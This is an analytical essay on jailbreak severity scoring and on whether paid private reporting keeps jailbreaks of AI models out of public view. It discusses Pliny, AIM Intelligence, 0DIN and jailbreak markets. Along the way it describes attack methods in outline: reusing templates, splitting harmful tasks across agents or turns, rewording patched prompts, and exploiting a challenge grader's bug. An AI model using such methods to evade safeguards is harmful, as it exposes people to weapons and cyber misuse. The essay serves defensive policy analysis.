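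The scores depend on judgement. Two competent people could disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert, and a single point changes the level when a score is near the edge of a band. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last, so a small disagreement can greatly change the rated severity. The Forum could measure the problem by giving the same reports to raters at several companies and publishing how often they agreed.

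A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what other tools exist when someone assesses it, whereas a CVSS score describes the flaw itself. Jailbreak ratings therefore go out of date, and a list of them is hard to interpret without the assessment dates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this "baselining challenge" as an open question that the industry might need to answer together.

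The moving baseline also links one developer's ratings to another's safeguards. The Forum counts models with weaker safeguards among the tools an attacker already has. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, a new jailbreak of a well-guarded model adds little and gets a low score. That score accurately reflects attackers' options, but if every developer reasons this way, each can treat its own jailbreaks as minor because of the others', and all of them stay available to attackers. Raters could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models will do when their safeguards are working.

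Developers also have to consider more than what attackers gain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies weigh how their models help defenders, since many cyber abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. Neither scale has a component for this. A developer could correctly rate a jailbreak as high severity and still do more harm than good by blocking it with a classifier that stops thousands of people from repairing their code.

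Who assigns the rating also matters. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the model. If "critical" means CJS-4, there could still be any number of jailbreaks rated high, and Anthropic decides which rating each one gets. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. Moving the work to the Forum helps make ratings consistent between companies but does little to make them independent, because the Forum is the developers' own association.

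The post favors a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used standards for software security. OWASP has its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, at version 0.8 when the post was written, which covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so AI developers would be involved there too, alongside government agencies, banks and universities.

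OWASP's broader scope would also help in rating jailbreaks that are not about hacking. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, and neither the CJS scale nor the Forum's framework rates help with biological or chemical weapons. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI reported got past safeguards on biological, chemical, nuclear and explosive threats as well as cyberattacks. A rater using either cyber scale would score such jailbreaks only on the help they give with cyberattacks.

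## Does paid private reporting keep jailbreaks out of public view?

Developers pay for jailbreaks partly in the hope that finders will report them instead of posting, sharing or selling them. For a bounty to prevent publication, four things have to be true:

1. Some finders who would otherwise publish a jailbreak choose to report it for money.
2. Those finders can get into the programme and are willing to sign its NDA.
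3. Nobody else soon finds the same jailbreak and publishes it.
4. The developer blocks the jailbreak before anyone publishes it.

### Finders who want more than money

A bounty is most likely to persuade a finder to report privately if they have no strong opinion about openness and would get little from a public post except some attention. Such people surely exist, but the number of paid reports doesn't show how many, because bounties also attract people who start looking for jailbreaks only for the reward. Their reports help the developer, but most of them would have had nothing to publish without the bounty. When Google raised its software bounties, hunters found more of the most valuable bugs, which suggests that higher rewards lead to more searching but doesn't show whether they also keep findings from being published.

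The best-known finder with other motives is Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker whose claims about Claude Fable 5 were disputed by Anthropic. On 13 May 2024, about four hours after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, he posted a working jailbreak prompt for it. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. Asked about his motives, he said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." He described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. He also wanted to persuade people that content filters are mostly futile, and to free models for harmless uses such as jokes, songs and medical analysis.

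Money mattered to Pliny, who was doing contract work at the time, some of it red teaming. But a bounty with an NDA would have paid him to give up both the public victory and the public argument. He would also have lost publicity, which can lead to paid work. John V, who works with him, said in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview with both men, that Pliny's fame brings their group interesting offers. People who publish jailbreaks may therefore also earn money from doing so, but later and from someone other than the company offering the bounty.

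### The case for open release

Pliny and John V belong to BT6, a collective of 28 hackers that favours publishing its data. They mainly argue that no developer can find all the weaknesses in its own models. Pliny said in the interview that the companies "don't have enough researchers" and depend on outsiders more than they realise. If the results of that outside work stay with one company, other defenders have to repeat it. He also thinks it is unfair for a company to collect attacks from volunteers and not let them see the collection.

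Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that publicly disclosing jailbreak techniques "is a public service", because "in a way we're helping do their job for them". John V offered some support for this, saying that several AI security start-ups scrape BASI, the Discord server Pliny founded, to build their products. If so, jailbreaks posted there reach defenders who would never see a private report to one developer.

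Pliny also argues that secrecy protects very little, because any experienced attacker who runs into a well-guarded model will "very quickly just switch models". He would rather companies secured the systems around a model, for instance so that an AI agent with someone's credit card number can't leak it.

The argument about sharing is strong when several developers have the same weakness and the forbidden output is not very dangerous. But attackers can read the same server as the start-ups, and may need only minutes to use a prompt that takes a defender days to block. The argument about switching models works only if another model is about as capable and easier to break. This is often the case for ordinary fraud or malware, but less so when the guarded model can do something no other available model can.

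The two arguments are also in tension. If safeguards hardly matter because attackers go elsewhere, then a public jailbreak does little harm, but helping a company repair its safeguards also does little good. In a 2024 interview, Pliny called filters relatively fruitless but also called red teaming the best chance of finding and patching harmful vulnerabilities. He could reconcile these claims by saying that some vulnerabilities are worth patching and most filters are not, but he didn't make that distinction.

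Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether publishing an attack method helped or did harm. In an interview, John V said that Pliny posted a warning in December 2024 that attackers could split a malicious task among several AI agents so that each part looked harmless. About eleven months later, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code in roughly this way. The warning could have helped developers prepare or given attackers the idea, but the interview offers no evidence of either.

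### Pliny and the 2025 challenge

Pliny's dispute with Anthropic began with a bug in the company's public challenge of February 2025. By his account, he adapted one of his old templates and passed about four of the eight levels. The site then stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted his previous answer, and the automatic grader kept accepting it until he reached the final message. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, written on the challenge's first day, confirms that a bug let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model.

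Pliny recalled that Anthropic fixed the bug, said nobody had won yet, and reset his progress. He saw little reason to start again. He publicly asked what participants would get out of it and whether Anthropic would release the data it was collecting from them for free. He expected the company to respond with a bounty, and said he would not take part unless it published the data. Latent Space also wrote in its show notes that he "sat out the $30k bounty" and mentioned his demand for open data.

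Anthropic added prizes and asked participants to follow its disclosure policy. Its updates to the challenge page don't mention a request to release the data, and Pliny said the affair ended without a release, so readers can only infer why Anthropic withheld the entries. The questions concerned chemical weapons, so a full release would have included working attacks and some of the answers the classifiers were supposed to block. Releasing only failed attempts, or prompts without the answers, would have been less dangerous.

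Pliny also complained that the grader made many mistakes in both directions, which is at least partly right, since Anthropic itself reported errors. One of the podcast's hosts thought that Anthropic had changed the goal during the challenge by asking for a single jailbreak that worked on all eight levels. That looks wrong, because VentureBeat's first-day article already described the task as using one jailbreak to beat every level.

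This is only one case, and most of the detail comes from Pliny, speaking ten months later. Still, it shows that a well-known finder turned down a chance at the money because of what would happen to the data. By his own account he had no jailbreak that passed all eight levels, so the case isn't evidence that the bounty failed to stop a publication. He also gave up less by refusing than it might seem, since he would have had to start from the beginning.

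His position is less absolute than the episode suggests. He said publication of such data "can be on delay", and accepted that people might want to keep some of it from an enemy. He ran a track in a HackAPrompt competition on the condition that the organisers release the data, which he says they did. A bounty that promised to publish at least a general account by a fixed date might therefore attract some finders whom a larger reward would not.

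### Publicity and sale

Companies can use a jailbreak to advertise. In a press release of 11 February 2026, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, the Seoul firm AIM Intelligence announced that its researchers had broken Anthropic's newest model half an hour after its release. The firm claimed that the model had given detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. In the press release, it gave no evidence that would let an outsider judge how accurate or complete those instructions were, and it didn't say whether it had told Anthropic first.

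AIM Intelligence sells automated red teaming and safeguards, so it benefits from headlines about famous models. The firm had already publicised a jailbreak of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in which it had the model write a mocking presentation about its own failure. Under Anthropic's bounty terms, the firm could have earned up to $35,000 for a universal biological jailbreak but could not have described it without permission. A company trying to win corporate clients may gain more from the publicity than from the bounty.

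The press release hinted at the type of request that had succeeded but did not include a working prompt. A firm can get most of the publicity this way while giving attackers much less than a full release would. Developers could encourage this by letting bounty participants announce, after the fix, that they had found a jailbreak. That would reveal little and give firms that want publicity a reason to report.

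A finder can also sell jailbreaks to people who want to misuse a model. Researchers at Open Measures, which tracks threats across social platforms, say people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, added that people use X for promotion and link from there to places where others work on new techniques, but he called this more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

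Two other security companies describe a similar trade. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, GitHub and Telegram, and in marketplace-like conversations. She writes that many of the earlier prompts in circulation were unverified and often didn't work. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes offers of jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on a Telegram channel, and discussion of alleged jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All three companies sell protection against such threats. An offer on Telegram is also weak evidence that the jailbreak works.

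None of these accounts gives prices that can be compared with a bounty. Selling has a clear advantage, because the same prompt can go to many buyers, whereas a developer pays for it once. A bounty might still attract a seller who worries about prosecution or buyers who don't pay. A jailbreak sold privately can also be dangerous while staying out of public view, since fifty criminals may have bought it without it ever appearing on a public website, and a count of public posts would miss it.

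### Who gets in

Someone who finds a jailbreak and would rather be paid than publish it still has to be admitted to a bounty program. For its 2025 bounty round, Anthropic invited applications from experienced red teamers and people who had "demonstrated expertise" in jailbreaking language models. That requirement is sensible for choosing testers but poorly suited to preventing publication, because it leaves out a student or hobbyist who stumbles on a jailbreak. In 2024 Anthropic invited only about half of its applicants, and anyone it rejected could still publish whatever they found on the ordinary product.

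The limits on subject matter have a similar effect. Most of what Pliny claimed to have obtained from Fable 5 concerned subjects other than biology, such as cybersecurity and explosives. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's advertised jailbreak rewards cover those subjects, so he might have had nothing eligible to submit even if he had accepted the NDA.

People who dislike secrecy sometimes accept it in exchange for access to new models. According to the podcast's show notes, BT6 isn't interested in work whose data it can't publish, but John V said in the interview that the group will sign a confidentiality clause if it can't test the latest technology otherwise. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. Early access to an unreleased model may therefore recruit some finders better than money does. It is also safer for the developer, since a jailbreak found before launch can't yet spread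 among users.

### When several people have the same jailbreak

An NDA binds only the person who signs it. Suppose five people know the same jailbreak, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it within a month. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that the jailbreak becomes public is 67%. If the developer pays one of them to keep quiet, the other four can still publish, and the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

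The benefit of one person's silence depends heavily on how many others hold the jailbreak.

| People who hold it | Chance of publication, nobody paid | Chance of publication, one paid for silence | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 16 |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 8 |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 3 |

A repair changes the result much more. The next table gives the chance that someone publishes the jailbreak while it still works, assuming that each person who hasn't yet published it has the same small chance of doing so every day of the month and that one of them reports it on the first day.

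| Time until a working fix | The person who reported it may also publish | The person who reported it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 3% |
| 10 days | 31% | 26% |
| No fix within the month | 67% | 59% |

In this example, an unpaid report with no promise of silence leaves a 4% risk if the developer fixes the jailbreak in one day, while paying for silence without fixing anything leaves a 59% risk. Most of the value of a private channel therefore comes from how quickly the developer acts on the report, and paying for silence seems to add little here. A reward can still be essential, because it may be what persuades the finder to write up the jailbreak, and a developer can't fix one it doesn't know about.

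The assumption of independence is doubtful because people in the same online community may all publish or all hold back. In the extreme case where all five always make the same choice, the risk is 20% whether or not the developer pays one of them. Alternatively, one payment might persuade the finder's friends to report their own discoveries, which would make the payment more valuable than the table implies.

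It also matters which of the five accepts the money. Suppose one person has an 80% chance of publishing and the other four have 5% each. The jailbreak then has an 84% chance of becoming public. Paying the likely publisher reduces that to 19%, but paying one of the other four only reduces it to 83%. Bounties probably attract the unlikely publishers more easily, because someone who never meant to publish gives up little by signing an NDA. People who care about publishing are less willing to sign, as Pliny's refusal illustrates.

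It is unclear how many people usually know the same jailbreak. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's statement that independent rediscovery is no longer unlikely, but the statement was about software bugs found by AI models. Some features of jailbreaking suggest the same may be true of jailbreaks. Finders start from shared material, as Pliny did when he adapted an old template for Anthropic's challenge. The BASI server had about 40,000 members by late 2025, according to John V. He also claims that hackers were splitting attacks across several turns of conversation long before researchers published papers on the method. If he is right, the two communities reached the same general technique separately, although this is a weaker kind of rediscovery than two people writing prompts that the same fix would block.

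The time experts need to break a model is another clue to how much secrecy helps. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every frontier model it tested, though the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. That is a great improvement for the defender, but other skilled people can also spend a working day on an attack. They might find a different jailbreak from the one reported privately to the developer, in which case keeping the first one secret would not have helped.

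### How long known jailbreaks keep working

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it could usually adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. In the example above, that corresponds to a 3% to 26% chance that someone else publishes first. The estimate described a plan rather than actual repairs. After the government's order on Fable 5, the new classifier took up to eighteen days, and the model was offline in the meantime.

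A fix can also be less complete than it looks. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak, but Pliny said in the interview that, to his knowledge, none of his jailbreaks had ever been "fully patched". He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could usually revive it by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI blocked the exact text and Pliny reworded it. Pliny was boasting to a journalist, and he was describing the safeguards of 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened theirs considerably. Still, a developer should count a jailbreak as fixed only after testing that reworded versions fail too.

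0DIN has tried to count how many old jailbreaks still work on new models. Its bounty pays for jailbreaks, prompt injections and training data leaks according to their severity and impact. Whenever a developer releases a new model, 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against it. Hall published the results for three Anthropic models in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was vulnerable to 130 of the jailbreaks and its successor, Opus 4.8, to 91. A shortened test of Fable 5 found 11 that worked.

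The number fell by 30% between the two Opus models. The drop to 11 for Fable 5 is much larger, but Anthropic suspended that model before 0DIN had finished, so 11 is a minimum. Hall sees the trend as real progress and credits Anthropic for it. That is probably right, and 0DIN sells a scanner for finding such weaknesses, so it had no obvious commercial reason to flatter the company.

The counts are hard to use for anything more exact. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so 130 could be most of it or a small fraction. He also doesn't say whether the catalogue was the same for all three models, or what a jailbreak had to achieve to count as working, so a prompt that produces a rude poem might count the same as one that produces working malware.

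The counts also compare different models at launch, while the argument about repair speed would require following one model over time. Hall doesn't indicate which of the jailbreaks Anthropic already knew about. If finders had reported all 130 to the company before it released Opus 4.7, the result would suggest that private reporting often leads to no lasting fix. If most were known only to 0DIN and its finders, the result would mainly show that reporting to a third party doesn't automatically help the developer. 0DIN could settle this by publishing when it notified the developer of each jailbreak and when the jailbreak last worked.

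### Contests and new attackers

Programmes that pay for jailbreaks may also increase the number of people who can find them. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that he had started only about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before, so a motivated person can evidently learn fast. In the later interview, he said that he and many others had learned prompt injection by playing Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera. The BASI server runs small competitions, and he said members have thanked him because they learned jailbreaking there.

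In the example with five holders, a contest could easily add more risk than paying for silence removes. If a contest trains two more people who find the same jailbreak, and the developer pays one of the original five to keep quiet, six people are still free to publish. The risk that at least one of them does is 74%, compared with 67% with neither a contest nor a payment. A quick repair would reduce the risk in either case.

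Most people who learn to break models this way probably do no harm, and some go on to defend them. John V listed several BT6 members who work in AI security, and at least one winner of the first HackAPrompt contest later won a prize from Anthropic. But Open Measures found that people also use Discord to develop jailbreaks that others sell elsewhere, and what beginners learn is equally useful for defending models and for developing jailbreaks to sell. Open contests carry more of this risk than closed bounties because they reach more beginners and publish more of the methods. They can reduce it somewhat by setting harmless targets, as HackAPrompt did.

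### How to measure the effect

The evidence on motives, rediscovery and repair is only indirect. A direct test would compare how often people publish jailbreaks with and without a bounty on offer.

When a bounty has more qualified applicants than places, the developer could admit people by lottery and then track how many in each group publish a working jailbreak over the following year. If 400 people were admitted and 400 were not, and 2% of the first group published against 5% of the second, the study would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The sample would be about as large as the pool for Anthropic's 2024 bounty, so the idea is practical, though several developers might need to combine their programmes to get a clear answer.

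A lottery would measure the effect only on people who apply. It would miss finders like Pliny, who reject the terms, and it might exaggerate the benefit if disappointed applicants published out of annoyance. To measure the effect on everyone else, developers could open bounties for different topics at randomly chosen times. Independent researchers would monitor public posts and sales channels, test which jailbreaks worked, and compare the topics that had a bounty with those that did not have one yet. They would also have to check whether finders had moved to topics without a bounty, or from public posts to private sales.

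Developers could use their own reports to estimate how often jailbreaks are rediscovered. Suppose two groups work separately on the same model. One finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 15, and 5 are the same. The first group found a third of the second group's jailbreaks, so it probably found about a third of all the jailbreaks that exist, which puts the total at about 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of animals in a wild population.

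The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy jailbreaks first, so the true total would probably be higher than 60. Paying a finder to stay silent would be more worthwhile if the overlap were small, because others would be less likely to find the same jailbreak. Staff would have to decide when two prompts count as the same jailbreak, and the most useful test is whether one fix blocks both.
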